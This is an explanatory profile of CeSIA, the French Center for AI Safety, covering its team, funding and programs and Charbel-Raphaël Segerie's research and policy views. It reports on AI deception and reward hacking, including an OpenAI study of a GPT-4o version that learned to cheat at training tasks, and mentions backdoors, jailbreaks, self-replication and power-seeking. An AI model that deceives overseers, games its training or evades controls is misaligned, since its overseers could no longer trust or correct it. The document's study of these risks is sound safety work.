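# Who runs CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety: Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and his team

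## Who founded CeSIA and how its team has changed

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA, in English the French Center for AI Safety) is a non-profit in Paris. It works on AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether caused by misuse, malfunction or people losing control of them. CeSIA teaches the subject, does some research on it, and presses governments and international bodies for binding rules. In its launch post in late 2024, CeSIA listed four co-founders: Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (its executive director), Florent Berthet, Manuel Bimich and Alexandre Variengien.

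### Origins in EffiSciences

CeSIA grew out of EffiSciences, a French association founded in January 2022 that tries to direct scientific research towards a few large problems. In mid-2023, it focused on AI safety, biological risks and climate change, and had four employees and about 20 volunteers, according to *Introducing EffiSciences' AI Safety Unit* by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet. Segerie, whose name is also spelled Ségerie, headed the AI safety unit from 2022 to 2024.

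The unit mainly did field-building, which means recruiting and training people to work on AI safety. In its first year it taught accredited university courses and ran hackathons, talks and ten-day training camps called ML4Good. Dana and colleagues reported that it had reached 700 students, 30 of whom were already steering their careers towards the field. They also estimated that 43 people had become highly engaged, and that because of the unit these people gave AI safety the equivalent of 23 full-time jobs. The organizers made that estimate themselves, and the total appears to include the unit's founders and volunteers, so it is better read as a rough internal measure than as an evaluation.

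Political advocacy was a small part of the unit's plans at that time. The unit meant to spend more on teaching AI governance and to appear more often in the media, but to leave the promotion of concrete policy measures to other organizations. About a year later, CeSIA put advocacy first among its three activities, ahead of research and field-building, on a funding page on Manifund, a website where projects ask donors for money. CeSIA explained there that advocacy had not been a priority before.

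CeSIA's launch post dates its creation to March 2024, while its funding page gives May 2024 and names EffiSciences as the organization that established it. The earlier date may mark the decision to start and the later one the start of operations, but that is a guess. The center had no legal status of its own at first. When Nathan Metzger could not give through Manifund and asked how else to support the project, Berthet told him to donate to EffiSciences, which was CeSIA's legal structure until the team could register a separate non-profit. By September 2025, the press release of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an appeal CeSIA initiated for an international agreement on AI uses and capabilities to ban everywhere, described CeSIA as an independent non-profit. The date of the registration is unconfirmed.

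### The founding posts

The funding page named five people but gave no name for one senior post, head of policy. Three of the five came straight from EffiSciences, CeSIA's parent association. Segerie, the executive director, had coordinated most of EffiSciences' AI activities and taught its university course. Berthet, the head of operations, was still executive director of EffiSciences when the page went up. Before that he had co-founded and run EA France, the national group for effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good. Bimich, the head of strategy, had worked with EffiSciences' AI division since its early days, but CeSIA gave no other detail of his background.

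The other two had research backgrounds. Variengien, the head of research, had interned as a research manager at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California, and had written his master's thesis at Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. He was second author of a well-known paper on "indirect object identification", which traced the internal parts that a small language model uses to predict which of two names completes a sentence. Vincent Corruble, the part-time scientific director, was an associate professor at Sorbonne University and a regular visiting researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley.

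The policy post was the difficult one to fill. CeSIA already had the money for it, but on its funding page it listed, among the likely causes of failure, the difficulty of finding people with both a deep understanding of the subject and connections among policymakers. By the time of its launch post, it had hired Charles Martinet as head of policy.

### The first budget and the funders

CeSIA budgeted $338,000 for its first twelve months. Of this, $212,000 was for salaries for the equivalent of six full-time jobs, or about $35,000 per job. The team would have five full-time staff, plus a scientific director and a media and communications expert who would both work part-time. Another $74,000 was for programs, with $50,000 for research grants and internships and $24,000 for talks, round tables and workshops. The remaining $52,000 was for general expenses such as offices, equipment, travel and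 computing.

CeSIA had already raised $150,000, just under half of the total. That money covered the heads of research and policy and half of the executive director's salary. The posts for operations, strategy, science and communications still needed funding.

The launch post thanked these main funders:

- Effektiv Spenden, a German donation platform
- the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund
- Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors
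- the Survival and Flourishing Fund
- a recently established Swedish foundation, which CeSIA did not name

Some grants were for general operations and others for particular projects. Erasmus+, the European Commission's education program, paid for some of the ML4Good camps. Ryan Kidd, who distributes grants through Manifund, was the main funder of the textbook that became the AI Safety Atlas. CeSIA did not publish the size of any of these grants, so how much it depended on any one donor is unclear.

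Neel Nanda, an AI interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, asked on the funding page why such a small, new organization was attempting advocacy, research and field-building at once, and how worried the team was about being spread too thin. Berthet agreed this was a good point and said CeSIA might have to narrow its work. For the moment, he preferred to try several approaches, see which had the most effect and drop the others if necessary. He argued that all three mattered for moving France towards more safety, that they supported one another, and that more than 15 committed volunteers gave the team extra capacity.

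Berthet's answer was more convincing for field-building and research than for advocacy. The team had two years' experience of field-building and knew how much time it took. The research centered on BELLS, a benchmark for the safeguards placed around language models, which a few technical people could handle. If money or staff ran short, they would keep to a few benchmarks. The group had the least experience in advocacy, the activity at the top of the page. CeSIA had talked to public institutions about technical collaboration but, in Berthet's words, had "yet to engage on advocacy per se", and its public awareness team consisted of one person at about half time and three or four volunteers.

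### Board and advisers at launch

In a non-profit, a board normally oversees the management and answers for the organization as a whole, while advisers offer expertise and have no formal authority. CeSIA published a list of each at its launch without setting out their powers. The board had five members:

- Adam Shimi, of Control AI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI
- Agatha Duzan, of Safe AI Lausanne, a Swiss AI safety group
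- Alix Pham, of the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, which works with the UN system
- Jonathan Claybrough, of the European Network for AI Safety
- Milo Rignell, of LightOn, a French AI company

Most of the board therefore came from organizations in the same field. Claybrough was also on the staff list, as coordinator of SAFE, a project with the Global Partnership on AI to map risks and possible remedies. This meant that a board member who oversaw the management also worked under it, which is common in small associations.

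The three advisers were Siméon Campos, Fabien Roger of the AI company Anthropic, and Claire Boine of Successif, which helps professionals move into work on AI risk. Campos is another link to the parent association, EffiSciences, which he co-founded before starting SaferAI. SaferAI rates how well leading AI companies manage risk, according to SCAI's *Siméon Campos* (2025). It is unconfirmed whether the board and the advisers are still the same people.

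### Changes since the launch

At its launch, CeSIA had 8 employees, 3 freelancers and numerous volunteers. Its list of starting members has 13 names and does not separate the paid from the unpaid. The policy team had grown the most, from one vacant post on the funding page to four people: Martinet and three analysts, Jérôme Barbier, Jared Perlo and Su Cizem.

Variengien, one of the founders, had already left the staff by the time of the launch post. The post lists him among CeSIA's collaborators, still as a co-founder but no longer as head of research, and no one on the staff list has that title. He therefore left within months of the founding, though the exact date and the reason are unconfirmed. *Alexandre Variengien*, a contributor profile on the website of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), still listed him as co-founder and head of research in 2025. CeSIA's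 own list is better evidence because contributor profiles often go without updates.

The next full list of team members dates from December 2025, when CeSIA returned to Manifund to raise money for a diplomatic campaign. CeSIA's *From Nobel Signatures to Binding Red Lines* confirms two arrivals since the launch, Arthur Grimonpont as head of editorial and Pauline Charazac, a former OECD adviser, as engagement lead. It also gives Martinet a new title, head of public affairs, although the OECD's *Charles Martinet* still listed him as head of policy in June 2026.

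Two of the three launch analysts had left the team. Barbier was now an outside adviser on the United Nations. The proposal quotes him, as an expert in UN processes, on the campaign's "significant chance of success". His past role on CeSIA's launch team is relevant to judging that assessment. Cizem had gone to The Future Society, a partner in the Global Call. The Future Society's *Su Cizem* lists her as a visiting analyst. In Jacob Haimes's podcast episode *Drawing Red Lines w/ Su Cizem*, she speaks in the past tense of her work around the Paris AI summit with an organization in the French AI safety scene, and the show notes include CeSIA in her experience.

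| Person | At launch, late 2024 | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|
| Charbel-Raphaël Segerie | Executive director | Executive director (early 2026) |
| Florent Berthet | Chief operating officer | Chief operating officer (December 2025) |
| Manuel Bimich | Head of strategy | No later title confirmed |
| Vincent Corruble | Scientific director | No later title confirmed |
| Alexandre Variengien | Outside collaborator | No later title confirmed |
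| Charles Martinet | Head of policy | Head of public affairs (December 2025) |
| Jérôme Barbier | AI policy analyst | Outside adviser (December 2025) |
| Su Cizem | AI policy analyst | Visiting analyst at The Future Society (2026) |
| Pauline Charazac | Not on the staff list | Engagement lead (December 2025) |
| Arthur Grimonpont | Not on the staff list | Head of editorial (December 2025) |

The December 2025 proposal presented the team for a single campaign, so people missing from it had not necessarily left CeSIA. Bimich and Corruble are missing, as are Perlo, Claybrough and four others on the launch list: Markov Grey (research and communication), Épiphanie Gédéon (executive assistant and research), Hadrien Mariaccia (research engineer) and Lola Elissalde (communication).

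In a CV from early 2026, Segerie describes leading a team of seven. CeSIA launched with 11 employees and freelancers, of whom eight were employees. Segerie does not specify whether the seven include freelancers, so the team may have shrunk by four people or by only one employee. Part of the work had also moved elsewhere, as ML4Good was already becoming a separate organization under its own executive director, Nia Gardner, when CeSIA launched.

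CeSIA seems to have narrowed its focus, as Berthet had thought possible in 2024, in favor of policy, the team's newest activity. At its launch, CeSIA described its mission as reducing AI risks through education and information. The September 2025 press release mentions policy advice and technical research but not education. The three tracks in Segerie's CV (France, Europe and international agreements) are all policy work. Teaching has continued, though, and the same CV lists his university course and the AI Safety Atlas among current work.

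On 9 December 2025, Longview Philanthropy recommended CeSIA for $2 million over two years, or about three times its first annual budget each year. CeSIA stressed that this was only a recommendation and that it had not yet received any money. Meanwhile, it was asking Manifund's donors for at least $150,000 to cover the first half of 2026. Nine days before the deadline, the page showed nothing raised. It is unconfirmed whether CeSIA later received the Longview money.

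In May 2026 CeSIA advertised three posts, each based either in its Paris office or remotely in the EU or the UK. Applications were due by the 22nd. The head of policy analysis would set the agenda for CeSIA's policy publications, write public analysis and private briefings, and manage a small team of analysts and fellows. A head or lead of communications would be in charge of strategy, press relations and crisis communication, and an operations and executive associate would support the leadership. Only the communications and operations posts required French. CeSIA said its goal for the following 18 months was to build the institutional capacity to replace voluntary commitments by AI companies with binding ones.

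Who filled these posts is unconfirmed, as is Felix Gaston's position. Gaston wrote the advertisement as a member of the organization and invited questions from applicants, but he gave no job title, and his name is not on the launch list or the December 2025 team list.

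## Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's career, role and public views

### Education and early career

Segerie trained as an engineer and worked in neuroscience before turning to AI safety. According to the CV he published in early 2026, he studied engineering at the École Nationale des Ponts et Chaussées from 2017 to 2019. In 2020 and 2021 he took the MVA, a master's in mathematics and machine learning at ENS Paris-Saclay. He was then a research intern at Saclay with Parietal, a team at the computer science institute Inria, and with NeuroSpin, a brain-imaging center, where he applied machine learning to brain recordings. He also co-wrote a 2021 paper on artificial agents that learn by trial and error to keep their internal state in balance.

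From 2021 to 2022, Segerie was chief technology officer of Omniscience, a Paris startup, and built a search engine that partly automated reviews of scientific literature. He moved to EffiSciences in 2022 and led its AI safety unit until 2024, when he co-founded CeSIA. He has also been a teaching assistant on two technical courses, ARENA in London and MLAB in Berkeley.

### Work as executive director and outside roles

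As executive director, Segerie leads CeSIA's team and its policy work, and he still teaches and publishes. In March 2026, he co-organized a workshop in London with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. At the workshop, staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other leading developers compared the levels of risk at which their companies' safety rules take effect and discussed aligning those levels.

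Since 2024 he has also belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts. He contributed to all three drafting rounds of the EU's Code of Practice, and his CV lists him as an evaluator for the EU AI Office from 2026 to 2028.

### The essay against interpretability

In August 2023 Segerie posted *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* on the discussion site LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. The post criticizes interpretability research, which tries to understand a neural network's internal workings instead of judging the network only by its outputs. A "theory of impact" is an account of how a line of research would reduce danger. Segerie started from Neel Nanda's list of 20 such accounts and disputed most of them. He wrote that he had erred towards claims that were too strong, so that readers would challenge particular points.

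Segerie generally argued that other methods work better than interpretability for almost any purpose. The main purpose was detecting deception, where a model behaves well under supervision but would pursue other aims given the chance. He thought that if Google DeepMind's researchers ever found deception in a model, they would probably find it by ordinary prompting. He put the field at level two on an eight-level scale of interpretability by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, on which only the two highest levels offer any means of countering deception.

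He also used Hubinger's argument that a deceptive model need not contain any deceptive reasoning when researchers look inside it. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, a model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for doing so, and still take the opportunity when it comes.

Some researchers hoped to list all of a network's features (the concepts it represents internally) and check for dangerous ones. Segerie objected that a feature is not dangerous in itself. One that responds to pictures of guns may only show that the network can recognize guns. The danger comes from broader abilities such as hacking, which can combine many harmless features. Networks also spread concepts across overlapping sets of neurons, so researchers cannot check the neurons one at a time.

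Reverse engineering, or working out the network's procedure step by step, seemed no more promising to him. One of his examples was "Interpretability in the Wild", a paper on indirect object identification that Variengien, who later co-founded CeSIA with him, had helped write. The paper explains why a small model gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John" when completing a sentence, but not why those two names are likely completions in the first place.

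Segerie wanted more researchers to work on tests for dangerous capabilities, public demonstrations of risk and technical support for regulation. He also wanted developers to keep models reasoning in readable English, which people can monitor without looking inside the network. He put the chance that early human-level systems would reason this way at about 60%, compared with an earlier estimate of 20% by Fabien Roger, who later became a CeSIA adviser.

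In reply, the AI researcher Richard Ngo rejected Segerie's whole way of reasoning, arguing that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before understanding it. Ngo agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability, but thought that safety by design depends on knowing what happens inside networks. Segerie answered in the LessWrong comments that the electricity argument "proves too much", and that people can only judge a line of research by examining its particular difficulties.

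Hubinger's reply was more damaging to the argument about deception, because Segerie had quoted Hubinger's doubts about interpretability but left out his view that the alternatives were even harder. Ryan Greenblatt, whose view was closer to Segerie's, argued that the most detailed kind of interpretability would have to meet very ambitious goals to be useful, and was far from meeting them.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind pointed out that two of Segerie's objections apply to any technique for building safe models: the results may also make AI more capable, and a model may learn to fool the technique. Segerie conceded that his concern was wider than interpretability. He thought most alignment work, meaning research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, was less important than governance, and he had picked interpretability as a narrower target to practice his writing on. He held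 this view when he wrote the essay, before he took up policy work at CeSIA.

Around the start of 2025, Segerie graded the essay's claims one by one. He now thought he had been wrong to consider publishing interpretability research too dangerous. He had also underestimated sparse autoencoders, a tool that separates a network's activity into individual features. He wrote that "out of reach" was now a little too strong for detecting deception with interpretability, though detecting it without interpretability was still much simpler.

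He still saw serious gaps in the autoencoders. They reproduced only about 65% of the variation in a model's activity, and they could miss a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular trigger sets off, if trained only on data without that trigger. He remained more than 90% confident that coordination between companies and governments mattered more.

Later research has further weakened his claim about deception. One commenter called it "simply no longer true as of 2025" and cited OpenAI's study of a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat at its training tasks. The main behavioral test found no misaligned answers, but a feature that the researchers linked to a "toxic persona" was more active in this version than in the ordinary model. Looking inside the model revealed something that the behavioral test had missed. This is still far from catching a model that hides its aims, because the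 researchers knew how this one had been trained.

Part of the field has moved toward Segerie's priorities. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discusses a proposed shift from fully understanding networks to getting measurable results on safety tasks. It objects that, under this shift, comparison with simpler methods displaces work aimed at understanding. Segerie called for much the same comparison in 2023.

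### The limits of training from human feedback

Segerie was also a co-author of a widely used survey of the main method for making chatbots behave as people want, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
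2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices.
3. They adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behavior.

The third step maximizes the average of r(x) + λ(x), where r(x) is the predicted approval of answer x and λ(x) is the penalty term. The method therefore optimizes predicted human approval, which can differ from what is good for people.

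The survey has 32 authors, with Segerie listed thirteenth. His CV shortens the list to "Casper, Segerie et al.", which could suggest that he was second author. His individual contribution is unconfirmed.

"Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" sorts 23 problems into two groups. It classes 13 as tractable, because developers could deal with them by doing RLHF better, and 10 as fundamental, because a full solution would need a different method. The tractable problems include unrepresentative evaluators and incomplete information. In one example of incomplete information, a robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object because evaluators could not tell this from grasping it. The paper describes the boundary between the groups as soft.

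The fundamental problems start with human judgment. In one cited experiment, people missed more than half of the critical errors in a model's summaries, even with unlimited time. People also disagree. Evaluators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time, and a single reward model tends to reflect the majority view.

Even accurate comparisons can mislead, because they do not record how much better one answer is than the other. Suppose answers of type A are always worth 1. Answers of type B are worth 10, but evaluators recognize this only 40% of the time and otherwise rate them 0. Type B is worth at least 4 on average, yet evaluators prefer type A in 60% of comparisons, so training favors the worse type.

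Casper and colleagues recommended combining several safety measures that fail in different ways, and asked companies to disclose how they use RLHF so that outsiders can check it. They did not conclude that developers should abandon the method.

Later work has mostly made these problems more precise. In July 2026, *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* still described RLHF as the dominant method for aligning language models after their initial training. The paper cites a 2025 proof by Qiu on combining different people's preferences. The proof extends Arrow's theorem, a classic result on voting, under which no rule for combining rankings can meet a few reasonable conditions at once. Qiu's proof supports the survey's point that one reward model cannot represent a diverse society.

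The survey had left open how far RLHF causes sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a mechanism in which biased comparisons produce a biased reward model and training then amplifies the bias. It notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational and did not separate the possible causes.

Other results are more favorable to RLHF. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) proves that, if the feedback covers the relevant kinds of cases, quadrupling the number of examples roughly halves the gap between the trained model and the best possible one. But the proof assumes that human preferences take a simple, linear form, and the paper warns that relying on the result in safety-critical uses could lead people to underestimate errors.

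*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best possible trade-off between a higher reward and staying close to the original model. Generating several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one comes close to that limit. But the calculation assumes an ideal reward model, and real ones are noisy approximations, so better optimization doesn't solve the survey's central problem.

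### Constructability, or AI as readable code

In April 2024, Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon suggested in *From Deep Learning to Constructability* that language models could write AI systems as ordinary computer programs, as an alternative to neural networks. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, and the result is hard to read. Under constructability, every improvement would be a change to code that reviewers could read, test and reject.

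The code would come from a powerful model that the laboratory keeps isolated, because nobody can guarantee that the model is safe. Other models and people would review the code and test it in simulations, and only the audited program would leave the laboratory. Where plain code was too hard to write, the program could include small neural networks for narrow tasks. Segerie and Gédéon preferred many specialized programs, such as one for washing dishes and another for walking the dog, to a single general system.

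Their best precedent was Stockfish, a chess program that did not use deep learning before 2020. Over ten versions, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. They also pointed to Voyager, an AI agent that plays Minecraft by writing functions that people can read. But chess has exact rules and an easy way to measure success, and most tasks people want AI to do have neither.

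Segerie and Gédéon thought the plan depended mainly on whether readable programs could match large neural networks at tasks such as playing Go or producing fluent text, which nobody knew. Code-writing models have since improved greatly, which makes the plan easier to try but does not settle that question.

Their prototype gave the idea modest support. It recognized one kind of flower by combining small networks for petals, the central disk, leaves and stems. Replacing the petal network with another caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, which suggests that such parts can be reviewed separately. The whole system was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would give 50%, compared with 92% for a conventional network of similar size. The researchers also had to sort the image segments by hand, because the models they tried were too unreliable.

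Readers raised two practical objections in the comments on Gédéon's LessWrong post. One commenter cited the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behavior in innocent-looking code. If malice can look like an honest mistake, reviewers would have to catch every bug to be safe. The commenter suggested strict coding rules, such as a fixed limit on how many times each loop can run. Another commenter wanted a demonstration with text rather than images, such as one using a small model that writes children's stories.

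The proposal would require laboratories to refrain from releasing the powerful code-writing model directly, an arrangement the authors called very unstable. They also assumed they could neglect "deep deception", in which a system deceives although no single part of it looks dangerous. They considered their argument for safety weaker than their argument for feasibility, and said a culture of safety should remain the global priority.

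### The argument for AI red lines

Segerie's technical views lead fairly directly to his case for AI red lines. If nobody can reliably read a model's workings or train it to behave safely, a developer's good intentions are not enough. He made this case in *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, which the OECD published in September 2025. His CV credits the article to him and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley.

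Segerie and Russell argue for bans in advance because punishment comes too late for some harms. Fines and prison sentences can discourage fraud but cannot undo a permanent loss of human control over AI. When the Global Call launched that month, HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) quoted Segerie as saying that countries that still disagree about how to use AI "must at least agree on what AI must never do."

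The article distinguishes banned uses from banned behaviors, as the World Economic Forum (2025) had that March. A ban on using AI for mass surveillance applies to the people who operate a system, even if the system is capable of it. Banning the behavior instead requires the developer to build an AI agent that refuses to track the user's neighbors, even when the user gives a security reason.

A red line must also be precise enough to test. Regulators and experts would first mark out what is clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable, then use case studies to narrow the gray area. Self-replication, where a system copies itself without human approval, is relatively easy to define because it involves identifiable actions. Power-seeking is harder to define because a system may need more computing power for a harmless task.

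Enforcement would start before release. Developers would have to show with high confidence that their system will not cross the line, as nuclear plant operators must show that an accident is extremely unlikely. Internationally, Segerie and Russell favor combining treaties, declarations and agreements between particular countries. Blog Watch's *AI red lines* also describes an international body, perhaps modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would run the same checks on companies in different countries.

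#### Objections and answers

The first objection is vagueness. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something* describes the Global Call as a plea for "the broadest of guardrails", while Fast Company's *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (2025) presents red lines as narrow bans on the most severe risks. Segerie and Russell agree that vague lines are useless, but their own example shows how hard it is to draft precise ones. They suggest defining power-seeking as an action that gives a system "a substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future", which leaves open how much greater is "substantially" greater. In The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), experts were still discussing how to make the thresholds measurable.

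Verification is a more serious problem. Asked whether developers of current language models can prove that these will stay within a red line, Segerie and Russell answer "probably they cannot". The models are too opaque, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Segerie and Russell argue that developers should then redesign their systems, because the required level of safety depends on what humanity needs, not on what companies can currently achieve. Constructability would be one attempt at such a redesign.

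This answer is consistent, but it makes the proposal much more demanding than the word "narrow" suggests. If regulators applied the standard of proof strictly, they might have to keep today's leading models off the market. A weaker standard, such as passing a set of tests, would be easier to meet but would not provide the high confidence that Segerie and Russell ask for.

Segerie and Russell say least in the article about rivalry between great powers. They argue that competition is a reason for a global minimum standard, since without one each country and company has an incentive to put speed before safety. They add that China already requires providers to show that generative AI will not produce prohibited content, so requiring proof in advance is not a purely Western idea. A dialogue between Chinese and Western scientists had also produced a scientific precedent, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement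 on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). But a shared interest does not stop a government from cheating if it expects its rival to cheat, and Segerie and Russell do not explain what would happen if a major power refused to join or to admit inspectors.

Segerie again discussed the gap between AI's abilities and people's means of control in a Paris talk on 12 February 2026, ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026). The abstract covers wider access to dangerous biotechnology, AI agents that deceive, and the policies needed to deal with them. It is his latest public talk with a confirmed date, and no interview or post by him from the second half of 2026 has been confirmed.

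### Public appearances

Segerie has also taken these arguments to politicians and the general public. His CV lists two presentations on AI risks and governance at the French Senate, one of them in front of the minister for AI. He has appeared on TF1, France's main television channel, on the public radio station France Inter, and on podcasts and YouTube programs. He probably reached his largest audience by collaborating on a YouTube video about AI risks that got 4 million views. The CV does not date these appearances or name the video.

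## Who does the teaching and research

CeSIA's training aims to take people from a university course or public event to a training camp, then to a job or fellowship in AI safety. Segerie leads the university course, the Turing Seminar. Nia Gardner runs ML4Good, the now separate organization that holds the camps. Markov Grey is the main author of the AI Safety Atlas, the textbook that both programs use.

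People do not have to take these steps in order. ML4Good (2026) wants applicants who have already taken a first step into the field, but an online course, a local student group or extensive reading is enough. *Experience report ML4Good AI governance bootcamp Lyon May* is by a project manager with no background in machine learning who found the camp on a job board. The number of people who have gone through every stage is unconfirmed.

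### The Turing Seminar

Segerie has taught the Turing Seminar since 2022 at ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of France's most selective schools. At Paris-Saclay, it is part of the MVA, the master's program that Segerie took. He is head teacher, and Jeanne Salle was also teaching AI safety at ENS Ulm in early 2025, according to *AI Safety Atlas*, a request for donations on Manifund. About 100 students a year take the course across the two schools. Recordings in French are on YouTube.

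Both schools have built their teaching around the Atlas. Its chapters start with what AI systems can do and what could go wrong, then cover governance and technical safety methods. In late 2024, CeSIA was also holding about one small event a week, either at ENS Ulm or online.

In his CV, Segerie calls the course the first university-accredited course on the safety of general-purpose AI in the EU, but this is uncertain. In its launch post, CeSIA called it the first and only course of its kind in France, but put question marks after "the first one in continental Europe since 2022" and after a footnote about the EU. In the request on Manifund a few months later, the course was described as Europe's first, without a question mark. No independent source confirms the wider claims, so "first in France" is the safer description, though that too comes from CeSIA.

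### ML4Good

Segerie founded ML4Good in 2022, designed its curriculum and led the first camps in France. Carolina Oliveira, a former staff member, told Gergő Gaspar in an undated interview that Segerie had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a camp, and that the camp brought the most people into full-time AI safety work for the money spent. Oliveira joined later, so this account is second-hand.

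The camps originally lasted ten days and now last eight. By Segerie's count, organizers had repeated them more than 20 times in Europe, Latin America and elsewhere by early 2026. The organizers first recruited mainly students, but now also look for people with work experience, who are easier to place in jobs.

ML4Good now offers two kinds of camp. The technical camp involves a lot of coding and borrows some material from ARENA, a more specialized course. The other covers governance and strategy for people who want to work in policy, operations or the media. About 40% of its planned curriculum came from the technical camp. Segerie was due to teach at the first governance camp, so he stayed involved in ML4Good after it left CeSIA. For September and October 2026, ML4Good advertised two camps of each kind, three in France and one in the UK.

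Oliveira said that a typical round drew 130 to 150 applications, and that staff interviewed about 40 people and admitted about 20. Staff added the interview because language models had made written applications harder to judge. The interview lasted about 15 minutes and dealt mostly with motivation and future plans.

Teaching, food and lodging are free, but participants generally pay for their own travel. An average camp cost about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant, and most of the money went to teachers, assistants and other staff. The cheapest camp Oliveira mentioned cost €22,000 for 20 people, and the most expensive cost about €40,000 for 26.

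The EU's Erasmus+ program paid for only some of the ML4Good camps, according to CeSIA, so Segerie's description of ML4Good as "EU Commission-funded" is only partly right. An attendee of the 2024 camp in Germany wrote in *Reflections on ML4Good* that recent camps had received money from Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker.

The camps moved to a separate organization under Gardner as part of a plan to hold ten a year. When Gaspar interviewed Oliveira, the organization was running 12 a year with only two full-time employees, Gardner and Oliveira, and hired teachers and assistants on contract. Oliveira, who has since left, said the hardest part was reaching motivated people outside the circles that already knew about AI safety.

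### What alumni do next

All the figures on careers come from the people who run the programs. In 2024, CeSIA reported on its funding page that two years of teaching and events in France had reached more than 1,000 students and steered more than 30 people towards AI safety careers. In his early 2026 CV, Segerie wrote that "hundreds of professionals" had moved into such careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. He also reported a 98% recommendation rate among ML4Good participants, which measures their satisfaction rather than what they did afterwards.

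The higher figure is hard to check. A little over 20 camps with about 20 places each would have had somewhat more than 400 participants, so "hundreds" would mean about half of them or more, unless many of these people came through CeSIA's university courses. Segerie does not explain what counts as a career move, and the 2024 count may have used a stricter definition.

ML4Good and Segerie both name employers of the camp's alumni, but don't give numbers for each. These employers include the EU AI Office, the UK's AI safety institute, the French AI company Mistral, and LawZero, computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's organization. CeSIA itself and SaferAI have also hired alumni. Some participants therefore reach important institutions, but it is unclear how many do, or whether the camp made the difference. ML4Good selects people who already want to work on AI safety, and some of them would probably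 have entered the field anyway.

Comparing participants with applicants who narrowly missed a place would help answer that question. ML4Good already surveys participants after the camp, but there is no confirmed published count of career changes from those surveys.

According to CeSIA, a camp in Brazil in July 2024 led to the creation or revival of four groups in Latin America that recruit and train people for AI safety. Outsiders can check whether these groups exist.

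### The AI Safety Atlas

Markov Grey is the primary author and developer of the AI Safety Atlas, and in early 2025 was the only person working on it full-time. Grey had written scripts for Rational Animations, which produces AI safety videos, and explanations for AI Safety Info, a question-and-answer website. Segerie is a co-author and the book's scientific director. Vincent Corruble, who was scientific director of CeSIA itself at the launch, and Fabien Roger are advisers on the Atlas. Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet are contributing authors.

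Grey, Segerie and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Atlas*, divide the subject into nine chapters. The first four cover AI capabilities, risks, strategies for reducing the risks, and governance. The other five are more technical:

- **Evaluations:** how to measure what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave
- **Specification:** why it is hard to tell a system what people want, and how it can score well in training without doing the intended task
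- **Generalization:** how a system can remain capable in new situations but pursue a goal its developers did not intend
- **Scalable oversight:** how people can supervise work they cannot easily judge, for example by splitting it into smaller tasks or having AI systems debate each other
- **Interpretability:** how to study what happens inside a model

The last chapter is more favorable to interpretability than Segerie's 2023 essay. It presents the method as one tool among several, which could help detect deception but has significant limitations.

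Open Philanthropy and Ryan Kidd, through a Manifund grant, paid for the first six months of work on the Atlas. In early 2025 the team asked donors for at least €47,000, to keep one person on the project for six months, and up to €183,000, to fund a year of work with translations and paid discussion leaders. The outcome of that request is unconfirmed.

At that point the team reported more than 400 student users, including 250 a year from ML4Good and about 100 from the two ENS courses. The others were at the international study program AI Safety Collab and the University of British Columbia in Vancouver. The team called this growth "largely organic" because course organizers had found the book without marketing. But about three-quarters of the students were in programs Segerie had founded or taught, so the figures are weak evidence of outside demand.

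Later evidence of outside demand is stronger. AI Safety Atlas' *Impact* reports more than 1,000 students in total, including over 300 at AI Safety Collab in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 80. It also reports 7,300 independent readers a year, but that number is projected from website traffic.

Students rated the newer chapters 4.2 out of 5 on average and the older ones 3.7. The team's target was 4.5. The team had used AI tools to search and analyze hundreds of sources for the evaluations chapter and parts of the risks chapter, and it planned to revise the older chapters in the same way.

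### Two reviews of AI risks and safety tests

In 2025, Grey and Segerie also published two long papers on the same subjects as those two chapters. "The AI Risk Spectrum" covers risks ranging from dangerous capabilities to threats to humanity's existence, and "Safety by Measurement" reviews methods for evaluating AI safety. The classifications below come from the Atlas chapters, and the papers may differ in detail.

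For risks, Grey and colleagues use three categories:

- **Misuse:** people use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or to make biological weapons.
- **Misalignment:** the system itself behaves in ways its developers did not intend.
- **Systemic risks:** problems arise when AI interacts with other complex systems, such as the economy, even if no single user or model is at fault.

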